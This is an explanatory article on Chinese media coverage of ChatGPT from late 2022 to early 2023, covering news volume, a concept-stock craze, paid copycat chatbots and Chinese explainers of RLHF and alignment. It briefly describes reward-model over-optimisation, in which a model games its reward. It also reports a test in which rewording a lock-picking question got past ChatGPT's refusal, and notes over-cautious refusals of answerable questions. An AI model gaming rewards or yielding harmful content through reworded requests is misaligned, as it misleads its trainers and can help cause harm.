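# ChatGPT in Chinese tech media, December 2022 to March 2023

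## How ChatGPT took over Chinese tech news

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose or computer code, and it can take follow-up questions. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had tuned a model from its GPT-3.5 series with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people have ranked higher.

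OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. The Chinese authorities were still not blocking the service in February 2023, Ye (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, but OpenAI accepted no sign-ups from mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran, Russia and parts of Africa. The company told Reuters that conditions in certain countries made access difficult or impossible, but did not specify them. Anyone in China who wanted an account therefore needed a foreign phone number and a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (2023) described a retailer who sold US numbers for 5.5 yuan, about 80 US cents, and an Indian number on offer for less than a yuan. Companies had easier access than private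 users because they could reach the models underlying ChatGPT through proxies or existing partnerships with Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

For most people in China, then, ChatGPT was something to read about rather than use. Much of this reading happens in WeChat, a messaging app run by the internet company Tencent. Outlets, companies and individuals publish articles to subscribers through WeChat channels called public accounts. By WeChat's own count, there are more than 20 million of them. WeChat also hosts mini programs, which are small applications that run inside the app. The other platform that matters here is Weibo, an open microblogging service with 605 million monthly users, according to *Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

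The outlets had different reasons to cover ChatGPT. Specialist AI publications such as QbitAI, Jiqizhixin and AI Era write about models and papers, and reach their readers largely through public accounts. Business and finance media, among them Cailian Press, Jiemian, Yicai and Caixin, write about companies and markets. These are market-driven media, which depend on readers, advertisers and investors. Party newspapers and central state media include *Economic Daily* and *China Youth Daily*. These categories overlap, since *Securities Times* is a state-backed paper for investors. By late February, all of them were covering ChatGPT. *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023) translates a Jiemian reporter's gloomy piece on the Chinese AI industry, a report by the fact-checking team of the news site The Paper and a *China Youth Daily* feature on universities.

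### December: a story for people who work with software

The early enthusiasts were a fairly narrow group. In the first days of December, Jiang wrote in *OpenAI's latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* that the chatbot was a hit among "tech-savvy" users, who posted screenshots of their conversations. They had it write haikus, emails and code, asked it for advice about life, or just made fun of it. One Weibo user had it expand a few bullet points into a full weekly report and called this a necessity for anyone in the internet industry. Specialist outlets were already explaining how OpenAI had trained it. Interest was still small by Weibo's standards. Dao Insights' *Tencent restricts ChatGPT mini programs on Wechat* (2022) reported that the hashtag "ChatGPT" had just over 14 million views by 16 December, on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

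Developers quickly noticed that more people wanted to use ChatGPT than could get access to it. They built WeChat mini programs that passed users' questions to OpenAI and returned the answers, so users didn't need a VPN or a foreign number. Tencent removed the programs in mid-December. According to Deng's *WeChat kicks out ChatGPT apps after third-party services flourished on Tencent platform*, a WeChat search for "ChatGPT" returned no mini programs by that Friday, and one of the programs displayed a notice that its content was outside the scope of the platform's "open service".

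People could still use ChatGPT on WeChat after the removal. Pandaily's *Tencent's WeChat Restricts ChatGPT Mini Programs* (2022) noted on 16 December that tutorials for connecting ChatGPT to a personal WeChat account were still up. Most methods required an OpenAI account, open-source chatbot code and Docker, a tool for running software in self-contained packages. Once connected, ChatGPT could answer in an ordinary chat window or take part in a group chat. Setting this up was a hobby for programmers, which is consistent with the other evidence from December.

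### The wave after the New Year holiday

On 13 February, 海峡都市报 (2023), a city newspaper in Fujian, reported that ChatGPT had become a hit overnight after Spring Festival (22 January). ChatGPT was by then more than two months old, but this is roughly what happened on Weibo. *Multi-Dimensional Evolution Analysis of ChatGPT Network Public Opinion Characteristics* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides the discussion there into a slow germination, an explosive breakout, a bumpy decline and a stable phase. Science and technology bloggers were among the opinion leaders of the early period, along with major media and public figures.

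*Buzz Across Borders* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement of the news coverage. It examines Weibo posts containing the word "ChatGPT" from 30 November 2022 to 30 November 2023, sorted by type of account. Media accounts wrote 30,061 of these posts and all other accounts wrote 226,374. For comparison, the paper uses 71,457 English-language news articles from around 1,500 outlets worldwide and 807,508 Facebook posts. English-language media and Facebook users took up ChatGPT soon after its release, but Chinese media wrote little about it until late January. Their coverage then rose sharply to a peak in February and had fallen to a consistently low level about four months later, while interest elsewhere stayed high.

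To find when coverage took off, Chen and colleagues ran an algorithm that detects stretches in which items arrive unusually fast, and checked the result against the curve. They chose 27 January to 9 February, with 2,259 items. They describe these as the total for the period in one place and a random sample in another. If they are a sample, the counts below are too low, though the ranking probably holds. If 2,259 is the total, it works out to about 160 items a day, roughly twice the average for the year, and less than 8% of the year's items. So the wave started in that fortnight, and most of the coverage came later.

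Finance and technology outlets posted the most about ChatGPT. Cailian Press, a financial news service, posted 80 items in those two weeks, Sina Tech 64, the technology site IT Home 43 and Forbes China 40. No Party outlet or traditional central news outlet made the top ten. These counts don't measure how many people read each post. Together, the top four produced only about a tenth of the items, so many other accounts must have posted too.

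The outlets posted much of the same material. Weibo hashtags are long and read like headlines, so two newsrooms are unlikely to invent the same one independently. Chen and colleagues found 150 different hashtags on the subject in the fortnight, some used up to 86 times. One that spread widely was about Microsoft officially integrating ChatGPT into its search engine Bing. Phoenix Technology, another of the commercial outlets, launched its own hashtags and kept reusing them. On 7 February, the search company Baidu announced a chatbot. Three of the most reposted news items about it came from different outlets but had the same message and the same video.

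Chen and colleagues also see imitation in outlets' repeated mentions of the same companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba) and people (Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Baidu's Robin Li). This is weaker evidence, because it is hard to write about ChatGPT without naming OpenAI. They also read the most reposted Baidu items as expressions of national pride, which is open to doubt. An investor would have read one of their main examples, a Sina Tech post with 6,602 reposts, as market news, because it reported the coming public test and a rise of nearly 6% in Baidu's share price.

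To find out where Chinese outlets got the story, Chen and colleagues used a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve the forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past gives. They applied it to daily changes in the number of items, looking back five days. Posts by ordinary Weibo users very clearly helped predict Chinese news coverage (p < 0.001). Facebook posts also helped (p = 0.013), and English-language news only just did (p = 0.050 on one version of the test and 0.048 on the other). Chen and colleagues describe this as influence, but a Granger test shows prediction, not cause. If Microsoft makes an announcement and Weibo users react a day before newsrooms do, the users' posts will predict the news without having caused it. The published results also cover only one direction, so they don't show how far the news drove the users. It is fair to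 conclude that Chinese newsrooms tended to react after the Chinese public had started talking, and that the link with foreign news was looser.

The topics of the coverage matter more than its volume for understanding what readers learned. Chen and colleagues chose typical words for six topics and used a statistical model to assign each item to one of them or to a category for everything else. After cleaning, the dataset contained 22,635 Chinese items and 58,360 global ones.

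| Topic | Chinese news | Global English-language news |
|---|---|---|
| Responses of Chinese tech companies | 18.5% | 14.9% |
| Responses of US tech companies | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Concerns (ethical, legal) | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Finance | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| Education | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Regulation | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Other | 19.1% | 14.1% |

Company responses made up about 36% of the Chinese items and 30% of the global ones, while concerns made up 12.9% and 14.9%. All the differences are statistically significant, but with samples this large even tiny ones would be, and the gap on concerns is only two percentage points. The widest gap is on education. Chen and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because ChatGPT was not officially available in China and its effect on schools was less pressing there.

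The model's labels are probably imprecise, since it is hard to believe that English-language media worldwide wrote slightly more about the responses of Chinese companies than about those of American ones. The low Chinese figure for finance is also surprising, given what was happening on the stock exchanges. This may be partly because each item got only one label, so a post about Baidu's chatbot and its share price could easily be counted under companies. The shares also cover the whole year, so we can't tell from them what the mix was in February, when most readers first heard of ChatGPT.

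All of this evidence comes from Weibo. The long explanatory articles of those months appeared mostly on WeChat public accounts, and there seem to be no comparable figures for how many of those articles were about ChatGPT or how many people read them. Tian and colleagues, who collected 145,219 Weibo posts about ChatGPT up to early May 2023, explain that they avoided WeChat because users' posts there are visible only to their friends. That reason does not apply to public accounts, which anyone can read. Short Weibo items are also very different from WeChat articles of several thousand characters, so the study may well understate how much explanation was available to readers who looked for it.

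### The share craze

The Chinese stock markets reopened after the holiday on 30 January, three days into the burst of coverage. Investors rushed to buy concept stocks, which are shares people associate with a fashionable theme, whatever the company earns from it. Hanwang Technology, a maker of recognition software that expected a loss for 2022, rose by its daily limit of 10% on each of the first seven trading days, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT mania pumps up Chinese AI technology stocks* (2023). An index of ChatGPT shares gained 30.18% in a week, according to Tencent News' *ChatGPT set off a global capital frenzy* (2023). The same article reports that a luxury e-commerce platform rumoured to be about to collapse announced that it would combine ChatGPT with its luxury business, and its US shares rose 120% before trading opened. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, gained 40% in one day because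 investors speculated that its data might be good for building a chatbot, Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *ChatGPT users in China test AI chatbot's limits*.

The extreme case was Beijing Haitian Ruisheng, which sells data sets for training AI models. By early February its shares had risen 217% since the start of the year. In reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, the company said that it had no revenue from ChatGPT-style products and no relationship with OpenAI, and that it expected its 2022 profit to fall by about half. Reuters' *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023) reported this on 9 February, when the shares were trading at about 330 times earnings.

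A retail investor named Lu Deyong bought two of the stocks to make some quick money, but he told Reuters that ChatGPT was "just a hot idea" and that he did not expect China to produce anything like it soon.

None of these studies measured whether the finance media caused the rise in share prices. The timing fits, and it is easy to imagine an outlet reporting that a share had hit its limit and naming the theme, and readers then looking for the next company on the list. But some of the same outlets also told readers that the link to ChatGPT was thin. Feng's *Is ChatGPT chatting up the Chinese stock market?*, written for Jiemian in early February, said that the soaring companies had little to do with what ChatGPT does. It also quoted doubts from brokers. One had tried to produce research reports with ChatGPT and found that it got technical terms wrong. Another said that it could not reliably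 tell which of its information was true, and that each answer cost far too much for it to replace a search engine.

The exchanges intervened within days. On 7 February Shenzhen's exchange sent Hanwang a letter asking for a written account of its language-processing business. On the evening of 8 February Shanghai's sent letters to Haitian Ruisheng and to CloudWalk, another AI company whose shares had doubled in eight trading days. The Shanghai letters referred publicly only to "relevant matters", but investors saw them as an attempt to calm trading, according to Securities Times' *ChatGPT还能炒吗* (2023), whose title asks whether one can still speculate on ChatGPT. The article also used trading records to identify short-term speculators and some institutions that bought heavily and sold a day or two later.

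In the resulting disclosures, companies that had every reason to sound impressive had to be exact. CloudWalk expected a loss of 785 to 934 million yuan for 2022 and had earned nothing from ChatGPT. The filing from 360, a security software company, was more informative about Chinese companies' progress than most of the hashtags. 360 admitted that its own ChatGPT-like technology was only slightly better than GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, and a generation behind ChatGPT. The company used the technology only in-house and could not say when it would have even a demo.

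On 9 February, a front-page warning in *Securities Times* reminded readers of earlier fashions on the Chinese market, including 5G, virtual reality and anti-virus garments, and described people who promote fake concepts and then sell to those they have drawn in. The shares fell that day. It is unclear how much the warning contributed, because Google's parent company had just lost 100 billion dollars in market value after its own new chatbot shared inaccurate information. Caixin's *Shanghai Bourse Probes AI Firms' Stock Surge on Chatbot Fervor* (2023) reported that Haitian Ruisheng was still up around 190% for the year that evening. The next day, a commentary in *Economic Daily* said that hype is no measure of a technology's impact. These first official warnings were mainly about investors' money. Ye noted on 11 February that Chinese regulators had not commented on ChatGPT itself.

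### Paying for something called ChatGPT

Despite Tencent's clean-up in December, dozens of WeChat accounts were again offering a chatbot by early February, often with "ChatGPT" in the name. Many charged for it, although OpenAI's basic service was free. According to Wu's *ChatGPT knock-offs sweet talk China's questioners*, an account called ChatGPT Online gave users four free conversations, then charged 10 yuan for 20, about 100 yuan for 1,300, or 1,000 yuan for a year of unlimited use. A rival, ChatGPT Portal, charged 66 yuan a month for up to 1,200 questions, and a third account charged one yuan per question.

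It is hard to establish what customers got for this. According to *Chinese Firms Tap ChatGPT's Popularity With Copycat Versions* (Lv and Ge, 2023), an employee of the company behind ChatGPT Online told *Beijing Daily* that some copycats relayed real ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's interface, while the long delays and wrong answers of others suggested a different program. Chen Lijiulie, who ran a Chinese ChatGPT community, was more sceptical. He said in Sixth Tone's *In China, Copycats are Trying to Cash in on ChatGPT Hype* (2023) that all such products used either GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, or unrelated Chinese chatbots. One bot, when asked who its father was, answered "John Smith". Another account advertised its product as a "human" that knows everything and answers from its own thinking. People without a VPN may have tried a bot like that before the real ChatGPT, and its advertisement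 may have been the first explanation of ChatGPT they read.

The bots could also differ from ChatGPT in what they would discuss. Ye reports that when Reuters asked about Xi Jinping, ChatGPT replied that it had no personal opinions and laid out a range of views. One of the WeChat proxies answered the same question with a notice that the conversation violated the rules.

WeChat blocked ChatGPT Portal on 10 February after users accused it of "malicious fraud". In late February a larger group of services went offline, some with a notice about violations of "relevant laws and regulations". Feng's *ChatGPT ban* cites one operator, still in business, who said regulators had asked them not to talk to the media. According to Hong Kong Free Press, Chinese media reported that the authorities had ordered Tencent and the payments company Ant Group to cut off access to ChatGPT on their platforms. But two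 of the disabled accounts sent their users to new ones. When news of the removals spread, Hanwang's shares fell 10% in a day and Haitian Ruisheng's fell 8.4%, according to Yeung and Chang's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up*. Yet Haitian Ruisheng had told the exchange two weeks earlier that it earned nothing from ChatGPT.

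## How Chinese explainers described RLHF and alignment

Three Chinese-language texts explained ChatGPT much better than the copycats' advertisements did: a short industry brief and a long technical essay, both available by the end of December 2022, and a Harbin Institute of Technology report from March 2023. All three credit much of ChatGPT's good behaviour to RLHF. This training aims at alignment (*duiqi*, 对齐), which means making a model act as people intend.

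### Three steps of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method OpenAI developed for InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3. GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next piece of text, and a model trained that way on many exam papers might respond to a question with four more questions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps to do what the user intended.

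First, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). According to the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this step. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model.

In the second step, people rank answers instead of writing them. InstructGPT's contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and put them in order. Nine answers give 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give every answer a score. For one pair, its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is

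loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the person did prefer the first answer and 1.70 if they preferred the second, in which case training corrects the scores much more strongly.

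Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result. The formula accounts for whether an answer is true only to the extent that the people ranking the answers noticed. They sometimes disagreed, with two of InstructGPT's contractors preferring the same answer about 73% of the time.

In the third step, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely, a little at a time. This step needs little human labour because nobody has to read the answers. It is also risky because the reward model only roughly copies human judgement. If training pushes hard enough for high scores, the model will learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call over-optimisation.

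OpenAI therefore subtracts a penalty from the score when the model drifts away from where it started, which was the model from the first step:

score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. In the following made-up example, β is 0.2 and answer A is full of reassuring phrases that the reward model happens to score highly.

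| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| How many times likelier than under the starting model | 100 | 1.5 |
| Penalty | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Score after the penalty | 1.08 | 1.42 |

Answer A has the higher score but loses once the penalty is applied, because the new model has become far too likely to produce it. In a set of explanatory slides, Xu (2023) described the purpose of the penalty as avoiding overfitting. The penalty can't repair a bad reward model, but it limits how far the model can exploit one.

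Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, it did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

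### The three-minute version

QbitAI's *三分钟看懂ChatGPT* ("Understand ChatGPT in three minutes", 2022), by the analyst Ding Qiao, is the shortest of the three Chinese texts. The latest article among its sources dates from 6 December. A WeChat group that gives away industry reports added its own advertisements to the front and back and circulated it, so it probably reached people who didn't normally read QbitAI.

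Ding gives the three steps in the right order, but the brief doesn't make it easy to understand how RLHF works. Ding writes that ChatGPT's training was very similar to that of "its predecessor RLHF", as if RLHF were an older chatbot. This looks like a slip, since Ding correctly introduces InstructGPT as ChatGPT's sibling model a little earlier.

A more misleading mistake is Ding's claim that trainers compare ChatGPT's replies with human answers and rank them. But OpenAI said that it took a message the chatbot had written, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank those. Ding's version would mean that the model was learning to pass for a person. OpenAI used the human answers earlier, in the first step of training.

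The brief mentions that the reward model can be over-optimised, which is a fairly advanced point for a three-minute introduction. But Ding doesn't explain what this means and moves straight on to ChatGPT's long-winded style. A reader without a technical background would probably not have realised that over-optimisation is a basic weakness of the method.

Ding writes much more about money. Cost is the only con in the list of pros and cons, although a later page covers technical limitations such as false answers. According to the brief, one training run of GPT-3 cost 4.6 million dollars. The Chinese chatbot company Xiaoice had estimated that running its own volume of conversations with ChatGPT's method would cost 300 million yuan a day, or more than 100 billion a year, but the next sentence of the brief gives the yearly figure as "several hundred billion". The emphasis on cost makes sense for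 readers wondering whether to build or buy such a system, and Ding reports that most people in the industry were still waiting to see.

The brief has a short list of sources: *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times*, TechCrunch, the technology site Dataconomy, the English Wikipedia and one post on Zhihu. It cites neither OpenAI's announcement nor the InstructGPT paper, which may explain some of the mistakes. Its early readers were therefore mostly getting American news coverage in Chinese.

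### Did the tuning add anything?

Yao Fu, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, wrote instead for researchers outside OpenAI. In *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源*, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace each of GPT-3.5's abilities to its origin so that these researchers could reproduce the model. The English version came out on 11 December and the Chinese one a week later.

Their main claim is that a model learns language and facts during pretraining, and that tuning, including RLHF, only unlocks abilities it already has. Their evidence is that tuning uses far less data and computing power than pretraining. OpenAI reported using about 77,000 prompts across the three steps of tuning InstructGPT, while GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Tuning a similar Google model took 0.4% of the computing power used to pretrain it.

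This makes it very unlikely that the model learned its general knowledge during tuning. It is weaker evidence about skills and habits, because a few examples can sometimes teach a new one. Fu and colleagues seem to have been aware of this. At the end of the essay, they sort their claims into conclusions, hypotheses and educated guesses, and call this one a strong assumption.

They also introduced Chinese readers to the alignment tax, which is the performance a model loses on some tasks when it is trained to behave as people want. In the InstructGPT paper, the tax was a drop in scores on certain public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced it by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the third step of training. Fu and colleagues use the term more broadly. They point out that code-davinci-002, the base model OpenAI used to make ChatGPT,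 did better on many benchmarks than its tuned successors. ChatGPT in particular seemed to have lost nearly all of its ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation.

There was little evidence on ChatGPT itself because OpenAI did not yet offer it through the interface researchers used for testing, so the essay relies on what people in the field had noticed while using it. The alignment tax was still a useful idea for anyone planning a rival product, since it meant that the model that scored best on a benchmark might not be the one people wanted to talk to.

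Fu and colleagues credit RLHF with four behaviours: ChatGPT gives detailed answers, is balanced on subjects such as politics, refuses improper requests (with help from a separate filter), and declines questions about things outside its knowledge, such as events after its training data ended. The last impressed them most, because OpenAI had wanted safer answers and the model also seemed able to detect the limits of its knowledge.

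That was probably too generous. OpenAI had warned at launch that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and that it might claim not to know something, then answer correctly after a small change in wording. A model with a good sense of its own knowledge wouldn't do this. The essay itself includes an example of false confidence, in which ChatGPT said that 3599 was prime while also saying that it equals 59 × 61. It seems more likely that ChatGPT had learned when a refusal usually fits, which only partly overlaps with knowing its limits.

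### How a hypothesis became a fact

Fu and colleagues also suspected that newer models had learned to solve problems step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, as a by-product of training on computer code. The original GPT-3 had not been trained on code and could barely reason this way, if at all. An early version tuned on instructions was also bad at it, so the tuning was probably not the cause. Google's PaLM, with about 5% code in its training data, could do it. The idea is also intuitive, because programmers break tasks into steps too.

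But Fu and colleagues state clearly that this is a correlation, with no hard evidence that code was the cause. Models differ in many ways besides whether they were trained on code. The essay suggests a cleaner comparison of three models of similar size, one trained on code, one tuned on instructions and one with neither, but nobody had done this yet. The English version also includes a correction from Denny Zhou of Google Brain, who pointed out that the early instruction-tuned model could reason step by step, though much less well. That model may also have been trained on some code, which would weaken the contrast further.

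By March the doubts had disappeared. In *ChatGPT 调研报告* (2023), the Harbin Institute of Technology's natural language processing group states as fact that ChatGPT's base model was further trained on 159 gigabytes of code, and that this training produced step-by-step reasoning. Fu's essay gives the same number, but as the amount of code used for Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming. The Harbin researchers also list the same four effects of RLHF in the same order as Fu, so they very likely used the essay, directly or through someone else's summary.

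The Harbin report looks more authoritative than a blog post. It is dated 6 March 2023, has seven chapters, and lists more than a dozen contributors. It is also the most accurate of the three texts on RLHF. It explains how the reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability, and it includes both the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the text-prediction training that OpenAI mixed in to protect performance on other tasks. A reader who found all this correct had little reason to doubt the sentence about code.

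### The people who rank the answers

All three texts discuss the length of ChatGPT's answers, but they disagree on whether it was good. Ding gives length and detail as a reason for the chatbot's popularity but later lists wordiness as a limitation. Fu and colleagues count long answers among the abilities that RLHF brought out, although they admit that users had to ask for a one-sentence answer to get anything short.

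The Harbin group best explain why ChatGPT's answers are so long. The people ranking the answers tended to prefer long ones because these looked more complete, so the model learned to write long answers. OpenAI had said much the same at launch, and also blamed over-optimisation. The problem is small, but it shows how RLHF can go wrong even when everybody does their job. If people can't easily tell a complete answer from one that only looks complete, the reward model won't learn the difference from their rankings.

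The Harbin researchers add that ChatGPT's behaviour partly reflects what its labellers like, and that an unrepresentative group of labellers can introduce new biases. OpenAI had conceded this in the InstructGPT paper, which describes the model as aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers, and not with any broader "human values". The labellers also had to change priorities, putting helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

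A test from 24 February shows that rewording a question could get around the resulting refusals. When the Harbin group asked ChatGPT how to pick a lock, it declined, said that doing so was illegal and immoral, and suggested calling a locksmith, but it described the process in six steps when they asked how a professional locksmith picks a lock. The group recorded this as sensitivity to wording and as a way of getting harmful content out of the model.

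The Harbin report also gives RLHF a longer history than the other texts do, tracing it to TAMER, a 2008 framework in which a person's evaluations serve as an extra reward for a learning program. According to the report, researchers used such methods mainly for games and robots until about 2019, then began applying them to language models. OpenAI's own paper begins the history in 2017, with simulated robots and Atari games. The Harbin account is useful because it makes clear that OpenAI adapted an existing idea. But it also says that TAMER's trainers talked with the program and ranked its replies, which sounds like ChatGPT and doesn't fit the report's own account of games and robots.

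If human rankings are expensive and biased, one option is to use fewer of them. The Harbin researchers present Constitutional AI, which the American company Anthropic published in December 2022, as a step towards this. They describe a model that learns how people judge harmlessness and then does the ranking instead. They leave out the "constitution", a written list of principles that the model uses to judge answers. The omission is unfortunate because outsiders can read and criticise the standards in a written list, which they can't do with the preferences of 40 contractors.

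The report makes a bolder prediction about the future of the whole approach. Its introduction divides the history of language processing into periods, each about half as long as the one before: 40 years of hand-written expert knowledge, 20 of early machine learning, ten of deep learning and five of pretrained models. If the pattern held, ChatGPT's generation of technology would last two or three years, until about 2025. Four periods are very few to base a forecast on, and the report's own chart dates deep learning from 2010 to 2017, which is seven years rather than ten. The leading systems at the end of 2026 are still large language models, but developers have changed a lot about how they train them, especially for reasoning and for working as agents. The forecast looks better if this counts as a new generation.

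### What "alignment" meant to these writers

In Chinese explainers, alignment mostly meant making a model usable. Ding writes that RLHF keeps the model consistent with human instructions, and doesn't use the word *duiqi* ("alignment"). The glossary by Fu and colleagues defines alignment as getting a machine to produce sentences that meet human expectations and fit human values. The Harbin report's chapter on algorithms describes it as following people's instructions with as few harmful effects as possible. All of these are close to OpenAI's usage in the InstructGPT paper, where an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless.

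The Harbin group says ChatGPT mattered because it was a new way of storing and retrieving knowledge, after databases and search engines. People have to learn a query language to use a database and think of keywords to use a search engine, but they can simply talk to ChatGPT. On this view too, alignment is mostly what makes the interface work.

AI researchers also use "alignment" for the harder problem of keeping control of systems more capable than the people supervising them. RLHF doesn't obviously solve this, because it relies on people to recognise the better answer. The explainers had most of the material for this objection, since they mentioned that labellers were swayed by length and that a reward model could be over-optimised. But neither Ding nor Fu and colleagues go on to ask what happens when answers are too difficult for any labeller to judge, and the question doesn't come up in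 the Harbin chapter on algorithms.

In two places, the explainers left out the larger problem although their source material raised it. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Ding's version omits the benefit to humanity and says that OpenAI wants to develop this technology and ensure that it becomes highly autonomous and surpasses humans at such work. Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI begins with the hope that AI can help to supervise other AI as systems become more capable, but the Harbin group mention the method as a way to reduce the need for human feedback.

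The writers' purposes offer a fairly innocent explanation for their narrow use of "alignment". Fu and colleagues wanted to help others rebuild GPT-3.5, and Ding was writing for companies that might use ChatGPT. For both purposes, alignment mattered mainly because it turned a clumsy text predictor into something people liked. The narrow meaning was still in use in autumn 2023, when the review *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) treated alignment with human preferences and the safety and controllability of large models as two separate topics.

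## What was said about the risks

The Harbin researchers define alignment narrowly, but their report lists seven risks: misuse, false information, leaks of private information, harm to people who talk with the machine, hateful speech, intellectual property problems and monopoly. The researchers attribute some of these to the technology and others to its users, and they want laws and norms to deal with them.

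### Seven risks, and remedies for some

The Harbin group use "misuse" to mean students cheating, researchers letting ChatGPT write their papers, and criminals using it for fake news or rumours. They expect people to keep finding new ways to misuse it, so they don't try to list them all. As a remedy, they examine software that detects machine-written text. OpenAI released such a tool on 31 January 2023, but it recognised only 26% of AI-written texts.

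They also describe DetectGPT, a method from Stanford University that needs no training examples. Another AI model rewords a passage, and DetectGPT checks how much this changes the probability that a language model gives the passage. A language model mostly picks high-probability words, so rewording its text usually makes the text less probable. Rewording a person's text changes its probability less predictably. The method needs access to those probabilities, which many AI companies don't provide. The group conclude that detection was not yet good enough.

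Their own tests from 24 February illustrate the risk of false information more vividly than the general warning. They asked ChatGPT how Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, uprooted a willow tree. That feat belongs to a monk in a different classic, but ChatGPT described the scene and explained its symbolism. It also insisted that the writer Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were two different people, while correctly giving Zhou Shuren as Lu Xun's real name.

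Most Chinese readers would spot these mistakes at once. The group worry more about mistakes in law and medicine, which users can't easily spot and which might lead them to break the law or treat an illness wrongly. They point out that patients were already using search results to argue with their doctors. They also fear that people who are misled often enough will stop trusting other sources too. They suggest checking a model's claims against known facts, and have less hope for methods that recognise fake news by its style, because a model doesn't write the way a person does.

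This worry is in tension with the group's claim that ChatGPT is the next way of retrieving knowledge after databases and search engines. The group's own table lists the precision of stored knowledge as "high" for databases, "medium" for the internet and "low" for large models.

The entry on harm to users is about dependence. The group argues that even people who know a chatbot is a machine may react to it as if it were a person, and that some may become addicted, lonely or anxious. Someone with a mental illness might also recover more slowly. The group offers no specific remedy. Three pages earlier, it recommended similar technology for emotional comfort and companionship at home.

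To protect privacy, the group would remind users to be careful and would limit what ChatGPT can do with personal data. The group traces hateful speech to the training data and cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. It also fears a monopoly, because many applications already depended on ChatGPT and would fail whenever it did, and hopes that open-source work and cheaper training will prevent one.

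The list has no entry for people losing control of an AI system. The Harbin group were interested in more powerful AI, since their last chapter has a section on the route from language to artificial general intelligence. But their chapter on evaluation has sections on accuracy, uncertainty, offensiveness, toxicity, bias, robustness and efficiency, and none on whether a model might deceive its testers or resist correction. The omission is understandable, because ChatGPT could only type answers in a chat window.

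### Jobs, homework and plagiarism

The public debate was more about jobs. On 11 February, the state broadcaster CCTV published a list of ten professions that ChatGPT could replace, including some in customer service, programming, media, education, market research and finance. The list's hashtag drew over 120 million views on Weibo, according to What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China*. That was far more than the hashtag "ChatGPT" had drawn by mid-December.

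Many commenters doubted that AI would ever replace some of these workers, particularly teachers. Others were surprised by which jobs seemed to be at risk. One had expected AI to replace manual workers first, and another replied that construction workers would still have steady jobs. A hashtag about whether ChatGPT would replace teachers trended the same day.

A hashtag about the American linguist Noam Chomsky, who had called ChatGPT "high-tech plagiarism", received 56 million views. The phrase covers two complaints, that students cheat by handing in essays ChatGPT wrote and that the model itself may take too much from the texts it learned from, which is a question of copyright. The Harbin group put cheating under misuse and copyright under intellectual property.

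They call ChatGPT a "demon king" for education, but their evidence is thin. They report that 89% of students used it for homework without saying who was surveyed or where, and the school bans they mention are American. This is consistent with education's smaller share of Chinese coverage. The University of Hong Kong, however, asked students not to use the technology for one semester. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean there, said in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* that the university needed time to agree on how to use it and to adjust its assessments.

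### Rules about content

On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued provisions on "deep synthesis", which means using algorithms to generate text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023.

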